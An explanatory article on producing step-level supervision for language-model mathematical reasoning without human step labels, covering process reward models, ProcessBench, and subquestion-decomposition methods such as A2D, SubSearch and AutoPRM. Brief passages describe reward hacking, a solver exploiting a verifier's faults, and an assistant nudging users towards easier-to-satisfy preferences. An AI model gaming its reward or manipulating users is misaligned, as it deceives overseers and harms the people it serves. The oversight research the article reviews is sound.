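# Generating step-level supervision for language-model reasoning without human step labels

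## What step-level supervision is and why people try to generate it

A language model usually writes out its reasoning before it answers a mathematics problem. Training it to reason better requires a signal that separates good attempts from bad ones. The easiest signal to obtain is whether the final answer is correct. A program compares it with the reference answer, which is known to be correct, and rewards a match. Training on that signal alone is called outcome supervision. Process supervision, or step-level supervision, gives feedback on each step of the solution. A step is any part that a reader can judge separately, such as a line, a sentence or the answer to a subquestion.

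A baker makes 4 trays of 12 rolls, burns 6 and sells the rest at 2 dollars each. The correct working is 4 × 12 = 48 rolls, 48 − 6 = 42 rolls, 42 × 2 = 84 dollars. If a model instead writes "4 × 12 = 50, 50 − 6 = 42, 84 dollars", its first two steps are wrong, but its answer is right because the second mistake cancels the first. Outcome supervision rewards this solution as much as the correct one, while process supervision penalizes it at the first step.

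On hard problems, language models often reach the right answer through wrong steps. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had people with doctoral-level mathematics check solutions by twelve open models. Among solutions with the right final answer, 3.5% of those to grade-school problems contained a wrong step, compared with 51.8% of those to olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH. The solutions came from 2024 models, so the exact rates have surely changed since.

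### Reward models and the first wrong step

Developers usually train a separate model to imitate a person's judgments, rather than giving the judgments directly to the solver (the model that writes the solutions), because the separate model can score any number of new solutions. An outcome reward model (ORM) scores a solution as a whole, and a process reward model (PRM) scores each step.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI built both kinds. For the ORM, they sampled solutions, checked the final answers automatically and trained the model to predict "right" or "wrong". This check would label the flawed baker solution correct. Their PRM predicts, at the end of each step, whether the step is correct. To rank whole solutions, they multiplied the step probabilities to estimate the chance that every step is right. Suppose a PRM gives the three lines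 of the correct baker solution 0.98, 0.97 and 0.95, and the lines of the flawed one 0.05, 0.10 and 0.90. The products are about 0.90 and 0.0045. Using the lowest step score instead gives 0.95 and 0.05, so the ranking is the same. In their tests the choice hardly mattered (78.2% of problems solved with the product, 77.6% with the minimum), though the product slightly penalises long solutions.

The last line of the flawed solution is hard to label right or wrong, because twice 42 is 84 but the 42 rests on two errors. Lightman and colleagues avoided the problem by giving no labels after the first wrong step. This kept labelling costs low and also made the comparison with outcome supervision fairer, since the only extra information in a step-labelled wrong solution was the location of its first mistake.

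Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, instead mark the first wrong step and everything after it as incorrect, which would make all three baker lines wrong. They note that PRMBench, another test of step verifiers, marks only the steps that are themselves erroneous, which would make two lines wrong and one right. Anyone who mixes step labels from several datasets first has to check how each dataset labels the steps after an error.

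### What human step labels took to collect

Verifiers trained on final answers came first. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems. They sampled many solutions to each problem and kept the one a trained verifier ranked highest.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) then compared the two forms of supervision on the same problems, using a 70-billion-parameter model. It measured final-answer error (the share of problems answered wrongly) and trace error (the share of solutions with correct final answers that contain at least one wrong step). The flawed baker solution counts only towards trace error.

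Their annotators saw the problem, GSM8K's worked solution and the model's solution, and marked the first major mistake. Of 91 candidates, 21 passed the qualifying test, which required marking at least three of four solutions correctly. The researchers later dropped the ratings of four annotators who agreed too rarely with the others. This left 1,560 solutions with 9,856 step labels.

The two approaches had similar final-answer error, 22.3% for a model that imitated GSM8K's worked solutions and 23.5% for a model trained only on whether its own answers were right. Their trace error differed more, at 11.4% and 19.8% respectively. One solution from the outcome-trained model stated that "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the correct number of face masks. When an ORM picked the best of 96 samples, trace error fell to 4.4% for the imitating model and 12.4% for the outcome-trained one.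 With a PRM trained on the human step labels, the imitating model's trace error fell to 3.5%. These trace figures are rough because raters often disagree about the steps of a solution whose final answer is correct. The 19.8% becomes 7.9% if both raters must find a fault and 31.7% if one is enough.

The researchers were surprised that their ORM's scores after each step agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. They guessed that a model learns to recognise a sound step more easily than it learns to work out the answer internally. The result matters for generating labels, but they warned that it might hold only where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. The olympiad figures in *ProcessBench* are a reason to take that warning seriously.

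Lightman and colleagues used competition problems from the MATH dataset and solutions from a model built on GPT-4. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were ambiguous or technically valid but unhelpful. To qualify, they had to match the researchers' labels on at least 75% of 30 test questions, and the researchers kept including hidden test questions during the work. Labellers could see the correct final answer but not a worked solution, which might have tied them to one method.

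The team mostly showed labellers solutions that had wrong answers but that the current PRM rated highly, since each contains a mistake the PRM missed. It retrained the PRM between rounds. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions this way made labelling about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing them at random. The team collected 1,085,590 labels, of which about 800,000 were usable for training. These cover 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, and the dataset is called PRM800K.

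The PRM picked a correct answer for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems when choosing among 1,860 sampled solutions per problem, a higher share than either the ORM or majority voting. On recent exam questions in physics, chemistry, calculus and competition mathematics, with 100 samples per question, the PRM scored 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

The PRM and the ORM had been trained on different solutions, so this comparison did not isolate the effect of the kind of supervision. To isolate it, the team used its large PRM to label data for smaller reward models and varied only the kind of supervision. The models trained on step labels did better at every dataset size. Lightman and colleagues attribute the earlier near-tie on GSM8K to the small number of step labels there, and their scaling curves are consistent with that explanation. The second comparison also used an early set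 of generated step labels, though the large PRM that produced them had been trained on hundreds of thousands of other steps labelled by people.

Steps are more difficult for people to label when the problems are harder. *ProcessBench* had three experts mark each solution and added up to two more when they disagreed. Although the experts could consult worked solutions, it still discarded about 30% of the solutions because they could not agree. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a set of step labels on recent open-ended problems, took more than 500 hours of human annotation. Both are test sets, and training needs far more labels. As models improve, fewer people can mark their steps, and researchers try to generate the labels as much for this reason as because of cost.

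### Why oversight researchers wanted process supervision

People wanted step-level feedback before these experiments, and their original reason was not to improve accuracy on mathematics. Ought (2022), a research organisation, argued for such feedback in the essay *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes*.

One reason to supervise steps is that some tasks have no outcome to learn from. Nobody can train a forecaster of 30-year consequences by waiting 30 years for each answer, and much of policy and planning has the same problem. If someone can split such a task into short subtasks that make sense on their own, people can demonstrate and judge the subtasks instead. Ought gives the example of a person deciding whether to take iron supplements. They clarify the question, list candidate studies, check each study's population, design and risk of bias, discard the weak studies and summarize the rest. Someone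 else can check each of these steps without knowing how the supplements will affect the person. Splitting the task is itself a subtask, so a system could learn to do that too.

The rest of the argument is that outcome measures can be gamed. An outcome measure only approximates what people want, and Ought expects that it will eventually be easier for a capable enough system to corrupt the measure than to do the work. Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant trained on users' overall satisfaction, which may learn to nudge users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action on its merits, the later change in preferences doesn't affect the reward for the action that caused it, so training doesn't favour nudging, though nothing prevents it.

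Ought conceded that tuning a whole system for one metric can nearly always improve that metric, and that image recognition and language processing had both developed this way. Process supervision therefore seemed likely to reduce performance. The results of Lightman and colleagues mattered to oversight researchers because they showed that, at least in mathematics, the safer method was also the more accurate one. Uesato and colleagues expected mathematics to also be a favourable case for outcome supervision, because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. In other kinds of tasks, bad conduct may improve the outcome.

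Ought's argument depends on someone judging the step itself. Math-Shepherd, a well-known method that uses no human step labels, instead rates a step by how often it leads to the correct final answer. The label is attached to a step but measures an outcome, so Ought's argument about gaming loses much of its force. Uesato and colleagues had already observed that even people who label steps may really be judging them by their results.

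### What people do with step scores

The simplest use is best-of-N, which means sampling N solutions and keeping the one with the highest score. The gains can be large even for strong solvers. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports a rise from 71.5% to 90.0% on AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from 52.0% to 73.3% on HMMT, a harder one, but its verifier scored whole solutions. Best-of-N needs only a ranking of finished solutions, which an ORM can also provide, so a PRM is useful here only if it ranks them better.

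Guided search needs scores before a solution is finished. The solver proposes several next steps, the verifier picks one, and the solver continues from there. In the baker example, a good verifier would drop "4 × 12 = 50" and keep "4 × 12 = 48" before the solver used the wrong number in later steps. But the verifier can only choose among the solver's proposals. Uesato and colleagues found that picking step by step gave slightly worse final answers than picking among finished solutions, largely because all 96 proposals for a step would often contain the same mistake. Results since then are better. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a gain of 5.6 points from guided search with eight candidates. Its verifier also reads the steps that follow the one it is judging, so the solver has to complete each candidate solution before the verifier can score the step, which takes extra computation.

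In reinforcement learning the scores become rewards, and training changes the solver. Uesato and colleagues had the solver propose 96 versions of each step, kept the version with the highest PRM score, and trained the solver on the resulting solutions. Trace error was 3.8%, compared with 3.4% when an ORM picked whole solutions, so on GSM8K the human step labels gave no advantage at this stage. By contrast, in a small experiment in *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), a model with about half a billion parameters did best on GSM8K, at 63.7%, when its reward came from steps alone. Reinforcement learning is also the most demanding use of a verifier, because the solver can learn to exploit the verifier's faults instead of reasoning better, which researchers call reward hacking.

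### ProcessBench and its F1 score

Best-of-N results depend on the solver as well as the verifier, so researchers also test step verifiers directly. The usual test is *ProcessBench*, which has 3,400 solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad-level sets. For each solution, the verifier must identify the earliest wrong step or report that there is none. In the flawed baker solution, lines 1 and 2 are both wrong, but only "line 1" would be scored as correct.

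A verifier that approved everything would score perfectly on flawless solutions, so Zheng and colleagues combine two accuracies. Let *a* be the share of flawed solutions in which the verifier finds the first wrong step, and *b* the share of flawless solutions it passes. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*), which stays low if either one is low. In the results Zhang and colleagues collect, the 2024 model Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct passes 97.3% of the flawless solutions in one olympiad subset but finds the first error in only 19.5% of the flawed ones. The plain average of these accuracies is 58.4, while the F1 score is 32.5. Papers usually quote the average F1 over the four subsets.

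The best PRM in the original 2024 paper was trained on PRM800K and had an average F1 of 56.5. In October 2026, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues simply prompted four commercial models to check the steps and measured scores of 79.8 to 84.9. A much older model, o1-mini, scored 87.9 in the original paper, so differences of a few points between high scores may reflect the prompt or errors in the benchmark's labels more than skill. Human labels still seem to help on this benchmark, since *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) found step annotations particularly important for it.

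### What "without human step labels" can still require

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu et al., 2026) ranks training methods by what people must keep supplying while the model learns. At the lowest level, people judge every instance, and at the highest, the model finds its own tasks and rewards. The paper adds that even the highest level depends on goals, data and tools that people made.

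Methods that work "without human step labels" can still depend on very different kinds of human work. Imitating GSM8K's worked solutions takes no step labels, but people had to write every solution. Math-Shepherd needs only the final answers. Zhang and colleagues used a separate, stronger model as a teacher to write the analysis of each step, but they drew further hard examples from PRM800K, so their method still relies indirectly on human labelling.

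Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude models write proofs in which each sentence came with a formal counterpart, and took the labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. They also used a teacher to separate real mathematical errors from slips in the formal language, and trained a much smaller verifier on the labeled proofs. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes the extreme case of training a verifier with neither step labels nor reference answers. This verifier may trail the best supervised ones on *ProcessBench*, but it is competitive at choosing among solutions and as a source of rewards.

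Many methods need more than one of the inputs below.

| What the method still needs | Who supplies it | For the baker problem | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions | Usually people | All three lines: 48 rolls, 42 rolls, 84 dollars | The imitation training of Uesato and colleagues |
| Reference answers | Usually people, through an existing dataset | "84" | Math-Shepherd |
| A teacher | A stronger model, which may have learned from human labels | "Line 1 is wrong, 4 × 12 is 48" | Zhang and colleagues |
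| Solutions written by another model | A separate model, often a stronger one | The flawed three lines, not yet marked | Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, who also use a teacher |
| None of these | Nobody, beyond the problems and a pretrained model | The question alone | *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* |

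## Splitting a problem into subquestions

A step verifier can only score the units it is given, so someone has to decide where each step begins and ends. The baker solution splits naturally into three lines, but a current model may write thousands of words of reasoning on a hard problem.

### What counts as a step

*TRACES* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on how to define a reasoning step. The most common rule is to cut the text wherever a sentence ends and a blank line follows. Cutting at every sentence takes just as little computation, but one mathematical step often takes several sentences. Developers can also have the solver print a marker such as "Step 1:", although according to *PDCR* (2026) this usually requires extra training on formatted examples. Another option is to cut where the model's uncertainty about its next words changes.

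Rules that split a solution at punctuation or line breaks ignore its meaning. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that a badly placed cut can make a PRM penalise sound reasoning. For example, if the solver writes "The baker sells" and starts a new line before "48 − 6 = 42 rolls", the PRM has to score the first piece even though it is neither right nor wrong. But better cuts may not be enough. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports that splitting at sentence breaks, line breaks or explicit tags gave no useful training signal for any of three model sizes on two datasets, even with several ways of scoring the pieces. The problem may have been the scoring rather than the cuts.

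A subquestion defines a reasoning step by what the step has to establish. For example, if the subquestion is "How many rolls does the baker make?", the answer is 48 however the solver words its reasoning. Subquestions help with checking mainly because each has a short answer that can be verified separately and compared across solutions.

Steps can also come from what correct solutions have in common. In *ConsensusBench*, Yan, Tan and colleagues (2026) sampled solutions from five models, kept those with the right final answer, and dropped problems with fewer than three correct solutions. GPT-5.2 then listed the intermediate results that the remaining solutions shared. This gave 5,577 problems with about seven shared results each. A program then searches each new solution for these formulas and numbers, and the fraction it finds is the solution's coverage. The method needs reference answers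 and strong models, but no human step labels.

For the baker problem, the list would probably contain 48 and 42. But a correct solution could price all 48 rolls at 96 dollars and subtract 12 dollars for the burnt ones, without ever mentioning 42. The benchmark's results suggest that correct solutions often skip listed results. GPT-5.2, which extracted the lists, answered 95.1% of the problems correctly and covered 86.3% of the listed results. DeepSeek-V4-pro, which had no part in building the benchmark, answered 95.0% correctly but covered only 73.6%. Coverage was also a weak sign of correctness for that model. A randomly chosen correct solution had higher coverage than a randomly chosen wrong one only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

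Yan and colleagues also asked people to pick out the key results for a sample of problems. GPT-5.2's choices agreed with the people's 62.2% of the time, but its lists included 90.5% of the results that people chose, so most of the disagreement came from the model listing additional results.

Coverage works badly as the only training reward. A 4-billion-parameter solver trained on coverage alone had the highest coverage of any setting (79.8%) but the lowest accuracy (65.0%). Training on final answers alone gave 84.1% accuracy, and mixtures of the two gave between 84.3% and 86.8%. Rewarding coverage first and final answers afterwards gave 87.2%, but with a different reinforcement learning algorithm the same schedule lowered accuracy from 83.0% to 78.2%.

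### Who writes the subquestions

The simplest way to split a problem into subquestions is to prompt a model to do it. In least-to-most prompting, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2022, a model lists easier subquestions and then answers them in order, with the earlier answers included in the prompt. Self-ask, also from 2022, has the model write and answer one follow-up question at a time until it can answer the original. People supply only a few worked examples for either method, but the model has to be capable enough to imitate them.

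Shridhar, Stolfo and Sachan (2022), in *Distilling Reasoning Capabilities into Smaller Language Models*, tried to teach smaller models to solve problems by splitting them into subquestions. Their teacher was GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and their students were versions of GPT-2. One student learned to ask the teacher's subquestions and another learned to answer them. In some cases GPT-2 large, the largest student they describe, beat a GPT-3 model about ten times its size.

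In this Socratic distillation, GPT-3 wrote both the subquestions and their solutions when a dataset offered only final answers. For GSM8K, GPT-3 wrote the subquestions, but people had written the solutions. Shridhar and colleagues found no advantage in training on GPT-3's reasoning where human solutions existed. The student model that generates the subquestions also produces all of them before the other student model answers any, so an unexpected intermediate result cannot change them.

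Reinforcement learning can train a decomposer without a teacher, but it needs a reward for a good split, and there is no direct measure of one. Recent work uses substitutes. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning*, reward subquestions that help a solver. Their method, A2D, works as follows:

1. The decomposer writes subquestions for a training problem.
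2. A solver attempts the problem several times with the subquestions in its prompt. The quality reward is 1 if at least one attempt reaches the reference answer, and 0 otherwise.
3. The format reward is 1 if the decomposer used the required marker and wrote something after it. The total reward is the product of the two, so the decomposer needs both.
4. The trained decomposer writes subquestions for the whole training set, and a solver then trains on the same problems. Where it mostly fails unaided, it tries again with the subquestions, and it learns to reproduce some of the resulting correct solutions without seeing them.

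When both roles started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks was 20.9% before training, 23.4% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 26.5% with A2D. For three other solvers, A2D improved on ordinary reinforcement learning by 0.7 to 1.2 points.

Chen and colleagues also tried showing the solver the subquestions on every problem, in training and at test time. This solver was ahead for the first 100 training steps, but then its progress stalled and A2D overtook it. They conclude that it had come to depend on the subquestions and explored less. That is plausible, but the evidence is one training curve on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems.

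The subquestions are a bigger difficulty for someone building a step verifier. A2D's decomposer typically writes two per problem, totaling about 60 tokens (word fragments). For a problem about 50 students and two clubs, one subquestion is how the given information can be manipulated to apply principles of set theory. A question like this may well lead a solver to the right method, but it has no answer that a checker could mark right or wrong, and the reward did not require one. When the researchers removed the format reward and rewarded success on a single attempt, the decomposer wrote a complete worked solution to this problem.

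Petcu, Kanoulas and de Rijke (2026), in *SubSearch*, instead reward properties of the split itself. Their 3-billion-parameter model answers factual questions with a search engine and may divide a question into as many as three subqueries. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, and the cosine similarity of two vectors measures how alike the texts are. The reward uses three scores:

- Answerability is the average similarity between a subquery and the top three documents that the search engine returns for it.
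- Coverage is the similarity between the original question and the average of its subqueries.
- Separation multiplies each subquery's similarity to the original question by one minus its average similarity to the other subqueries, and then averages the results.

Suppose two subqueries each have a similarity of 0.8 to the original question and 0.3 to each other. Their separation is 0.8 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.56. If the two subqueries were identical, their separation would be zero.

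Coverage and separation, equally weighted, form a decomposition score. Let *A* be 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer and 0 if not. Leaving aside a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward is

*A* + *β*(1 − *A*) × ½(answerability + decomposition),

where *β* changes during training. The second term disappears when the final answer is right, so the model never loses reward for reaching a correct answer through clumsy subqueries. It also means that nothing in the reward discourages a bad split that happens to end well.

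On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, SubSearch's answers matched exactly 36.2% of the time, compared with 29.7% for Search-R1, a similar agent trained on final answers. Prompting for subqueries while rewarding only the final answer gave 30.2%, so most of the gain came with the new rewards. On MuSiQue, SubSearch scored 10.1%, below the 18.1% of StepSearch, another agent trained without imitating example reasoning, though StepSearch had trained on that dataset.

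A high answerability score does not guarantee that the model can answer a subquery, because the score is based on similarity, and documents can closely resemble a subquery without containing its answer. In a failure that Petcu and colleagues describe, the model had to name the theater where the composer of the musical *Big Fish* is a resident artist. It found the composer's name, Andrew Lippa, but its next search was nearly the same as its first. The results were again mostly about the musical, and the model answered with the theater where the show had opened on Broadway.

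*Self-Questioning Vision-Language Models* (Amjith, 2026) uses the simplest reward of the three. A 3-billion-parameter model that reads images and text receives 1 if it writes at least one subquestion with an answer and its final answer is right, and −1 otherwise. On A-OKVQA, a set of questions about photographs, accuracy was 46.8% before training, 51.6% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 52.2% after reinforcement learning with subquestions. The difference between the two trained models is three of the 500 test questions, which could easily be chance.

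Subquestions hurt performance on easy material. On CLEVR, a set of questions about simple geometric scenes, the model trained on photographs scored 97.6% when it answered directly and 81.0% when it had to write subquestions first. Many of the subquestions did not break the problem down. For example, given a question about which sport is being played, the model might first write a subquestion about what activity the people are doing. Because the reward checks only that subquestions are present, a paraphrase gets the same reward as a real split.

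Even when correct splits are available to imitate, a decomposer can help the solver more if it also learns from the solver's results. Zenkner, Sesterhenn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example*, using short programs that transform lists. One decomposer learned only to imitate reference subgoals. Another also received a reward for subgoals from which a fixed solver could more easily produce the right piece of program. The imitator matched the reference subgoals more often, yet the solver succeeded less often with its subgoals. A good split therefore depends partly on which solver has to handle the pieces. The solver's feedback was not enough by itself, because without the reference subgoals the decomposer drifted into degenerate subgoals and fewer than 20% of test tasks succeeded.

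### Answering subquestions in separate contexts

Checking a solver's steps helps oversight only if its answer really comes from those steps. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) defines reasoning as faithful to the extent that it reflects how the model reached its answer. The paper compares three ways of prompting a model with the same base as Claude 1.3, on 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four datasets.

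In chain-of-thought prompting, the model reasons step by step in ordinary prose. In chain-of-thought decomposition, it writes subquestions and answers them, all in one context. In factored decomposition, it answers each subquestion in a fresh context that contains neither the original question nor the other subquestions. It then uses the answers to revise its list of subquestions, and repeats this until it has enough information to answer the original question from the collected question-answer pairs.

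| Measure | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Final answers that change after a mistake is added to the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy when the user suggests a wrong answer | −21.3 points | −29.1 points | −9.2 points |

If a mistake in the reasoning leaves the final answer unchanged, the model was probably not relying on that reasoning. By this measure, most of the improvement came from the question-and-answer format alone. The separate contexts made the model better at resisting a user's wrong suggestion. A fresh context does not contain the suggestion unless the subquestion repeats it. When the model answered the subquestions in one context, it was more suggestible than with ordinary reasoning. In another test, where the correct answer to every example in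 the prompt was "A", the three methods did not differ clearly.

Using separate contexts lowered accuracy by 4.2 points compared with chain of thought. Radhakrishnan and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense without the original question, then asked them again instead of fixing them. The test with added mistakes also suggests that a solver that relies on its sub-answers will follow wrong ones too, so greater faithfulness makes it more important to check each sub-answer before the next subquestion uses it.

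The study used one model, which is now old. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) reimplemented the separate-context method for three recent open models and 100 questions designed to elicit social bias. It measured how much each fact in a question affected the answer, and how closely this matched the facts that the explanation credited. The correlation rose for all three models (from 0.780 to 0.825, 0.733 to 0.781, and 0.622 to 0.717), but the uncertainty intervals overlapped. A second measure, how well an explanation helped another model predict answers to altered questions, improved slightly for two models and fell from 0.102 to 0.027 for the third.

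Newer results mostly show the same effect, but it looks much smaller. Luo and colleagues note that the method can fail because the model still reads the whole question when it chooses the subquestions. A bias can therefore affect which subquestions it chooses, even if the bias never reaches the contexts where the model answers them. Checking the sub-answers would not reveal this.

### Splitting the baker problem badly

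A sensible split of the baker problem has three subquestions: how many rolls the baker makes, how many are left, and how much they bring in. Here are three worse splits.

| Split | Subquestions and correct answers |
|---|---|
| Too coarse | How many rolls does the baker sell? 42. How much do they bring in? 84 dollars. |
| Too fine | How many trays are there? 4. How many rolls are on each? 12. How many rolls does the baker make? 48. How many burn? 6. How many are left? 42. What does one cost? 2 dollars. How much do they bring in? 84 dollars. |
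| Wrong | How many rolls does the baker make? 48. What does one cost? 2 dollars. How much do 48 rolls bring in? 96 dollars. |

The solution "4 × 12 = 50, 50 − 6 = 42, 84 dollars" contains two mistakes that cancel out. The coarse split puts both in the first subquestion, so a checker who sees only the sub-answers finds 42 and 84 and passes the solution. With the sensible split, the checker also sees the 50 and can catch the error.

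The fine split makes the same solution look better than it is. If only the lines that are themselves mistaken count as wrong, one of three lines is right in the original solution and five of seven are right here, because four of the answers merely copy numbers from the problem. The extra steps can also lower the scores of correct solutions. If a PRM gives every correct step a score of 0.98 and the scores are multiplied, a three-step solution gets 0.94 and a seven-step solution gets 0.87. Fact-checking has a similar problem. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) splits the claim that *The String* is a collection of poetry into pieces such as "String exists", which are true but barely informative. AutoPRM uses a trained decomposer with an adjustable setting for how finely it splits a problem.

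The wrong split is the most dangerous of the three because every sub-answer is correct even though no subquestion accounts for the burnt rolls. A step verifier that checks only the sub-answers will approve all three steps, and the solver will report 96 dollars.

The split must therefore be checked separately from the answers. One way to check coverage is to list every number and condition in the problem and note which subquestion uses each. In the wrong split, no subquestion would use the 6 burnt rolls. Some problems contain irrelevant numbers, so an unused number is a reason to recheck the split rather than reject it automatically. If there is a reference answer, the final answer can be checked against it. When every sub-answer is right but the final answer is wrong, either the split is missing something or the sub-answers were combined incorrectly. Without a reference answer, one can compare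 the results of two independently written splits, although splits by the same model may share an omission.

You can check whether a subquestion is answerable by sampling several replies to it, each in a fresh context with only the earlier answers it needs. "How many are left?" will fail this test, but "A baker has 48 rolls and burns 6. How many are left?" will pass. Vague hints, such as A2D's question about set theory, should also fail because the replies will not converge on one short answer. The replies can agree even when a premise is false. If an earlier mistake turned 48 into 50, the model will consistently answer 44 instead of 42.

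A subquestion may be redundant if it paraphrases the original question or if its answer already appears in the problem. One way to check is to remove it and see whether the solver can still reach the same result from the others. Similarity scores can suggest candidates, but they are a poor basis for deletion. "How many rolls burn?" and "How many rolls are sold?" differ by only a couple of words, but they refer to different quantities, and confusing them could give the wrong income for the baker.

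## A complete pipeline: decomposer, solver and step verifier

*AutoPRM* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) combines a decomposer, a solver and a step verifier, all trained without human step labels. (This is a different group from the Chen and colleagues who built A2D.) The parts are simple, and the paper compares the full system with a solver trained on human step labels. It uses LLaMA-2-7B throughout, an open model from 2023 that solved 41.6% of GSM8K after ordinary fine-tuning, so the differences between methods matter more today than the scores.

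### Turning worked solutions into subquestions

The pipeline starts from worked solutions and treats each sentence as the answer to an unwritten subquestion. In the baker problem, "The baker makes 4 × 12 = 48 rolls" answers the subquestion "How many rolls does the baker make?" Because the answers exist before the questions, every subquestion has a known result. The method assumes that each sentence is a valid step, so a sentence with two calculations gets one subquestion for both.

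Chen and colleagues use GPT-3.5 to write subquestions for a small part of the dataset, then fine-tune a helper model, LLaMA-2, on these examples to write the rest. For GSM8K, they prompt GPT-3.5 to restate the facts that a subquestion needs and leave out the others. In one example, about a woman who sells duck eggs, the subquestion repeats how many eggs the ducks lay and how many she uses herself before asking how many she sells, so it makes sense without the original problem.

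The decomposer's prompt is written less carefully. In the example Chen and colleagues print, the problem is about Tobias, who is saving for shoes, but the subquestions ask how much money "John" and "Tim" saved.

### Training one model to ask and answer

A new problem has no worked solution, so the decomposer has to write subquestions from the problem alone. Chen and colleagues train a single model to do this and to answer the subquestions. Let *p* be the problem, *q*ₜ the subquestion at position *t*, and *s*ₜ its sub-answer. For each problem, training minimises

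−Σₜ log *P*(*q*ₜ | earlier subquestions, *p*) − Σₜ log *P*(*s*ₜ | earlier sub-answers, *q*ₜ, *q*ₜ₊₁).

The sum over subquestions is small when the model assigns high probabilities to the reference subquestions, and the same holds for the sum over sub-answers. A subquestion with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11. The formula omits *p* from the answering part, although the wording of the answering prompt suggests that the solver receives the problem's conditions.

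The paper's reason for sharing one model is that a decomposer trained alone may overfit and generate questions without regard to whether they help solve the problem. It also cites education research in which asking questions and solving problems reinforce each other. It does not compare the shared model with two separate models trained the same way, so the benefit of sharing is unknown.

The term *q*ₜ₊₁ means that the solver reads the next subquestion before it answers the current one. Chen and colleagues call this context-guided decoding, an idea they borrow from code models that fill a gap using the text before and after it. If the current subquestion is "How many are left?" and the next is "How much do they bring in at 2 dollars each?", the second question shows that the solver should count rolls fit for sale. Without it, the solver might give a true answer that doesn't help with the rest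 of the problem.

Context-guided decoding raised accuracy from 58.9% to 59.3% on GSM8K and from 12.7% to 13.2% on MATH. On GSM8K's usual test set of 1,319 problems, the gain is about five more correct answers. According to the abstract, the technique avoids "reward tampering", meaning sub-answers that score well without helping to solve the problem, but the paper's experiments measure only accuracy. The published algorithm is the better one to implement because it puts both subquestions before the sub-answer. The preprint's version appends the next subquestion after the sub-answer, which would be too late to guide the solver.

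### Labelling sub-answers by matching

To train the verifier, Chen and colleagues have the solver answer subquestions. They label each answer 1 if its result equals the reference result from the worked solution and 0 if not. The verifier is a PRM trained on these labels, so its step score is the estimated probability that a sub-answer is correct.

Here are the labels that the flawed baker solution would get from matching and from the two conventions described earlier for labelling steps after an error.

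| Line | Reference result | Matching | Everything after the first error is wrong | Only mistaken lines are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 12 = 50 | 48 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| 50 − 6 = 42 | 42 | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
| 42 × 2 = 84 | 84 | Correct | Wrong | Correct |

Matching marks 42 as correct even though 50 − 6 is 44. It labels results rather than reasoning, so in that sense it is outcome supervision applied to smaller problems. Chen and colleagues call their verifier an "intermediate outcome verifier".

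Faulty reasoning will seldom produce the right number when a subquestion takes only one calculation, whereas two mistakes can cancel out in a long solution. This protection is weaker for yes-or-no answers. Chen and colleagues rewrote the subquestions for StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need background facts, so that they could also be answered "yes" or "no". A solver that guesses would match the reference about half the time, so a match is weak evidence of sound reasoning.

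Matching can also reject good work, such as the correct baker solution that never mentions 42. Subquestions reduce this problem because they specify which quantity the solver should report. Uesato and colleagues had trained a verifier on labels from matching intermediate numbers, without subquestions. Final-answer error on GSM8K was 15.9%, compared with 14.1% for the verifier trained on human step labels and 14.8% for one trained only on final answers. The gaps are small, but these results don't show that matching numbers was better than using the final answer alone.

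When the finished system solves a new problem, it has no reference results, and the verifier must judge subquestions the decomposer just wrote. The verifier would probably still work on the baker problem, because it should give "4 × 12 = 50" a low score. The harm occurs earlier, during training, when the verifier learns from the bad label that "50 − 6 = 42" is acceptable.

### Improving the solver and choosing its answers

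Chen and colleagues train the solver against the verifier by expert iteration, which alternates between finding better solutions and learning to imitate them:

1. The solver writes several candidates for each training problem.
2. The verifier scores them, and the system keeps the highest-scoring ones.
3. The solver trains on those as if they were worked solutions, and the cycle starts again.

The solver trains only on solutions that scored well and gets no direct penalty for the others. Chen and colleagues ran five rounds and kept the version with the lowest final-answer error on held-out problems, so this step also uses reference answers. Uesato and colleagues also ran five rounds. In their early experiments, retraining the reward model between rounds made no significant difference for solvers first trained on worked solutions.

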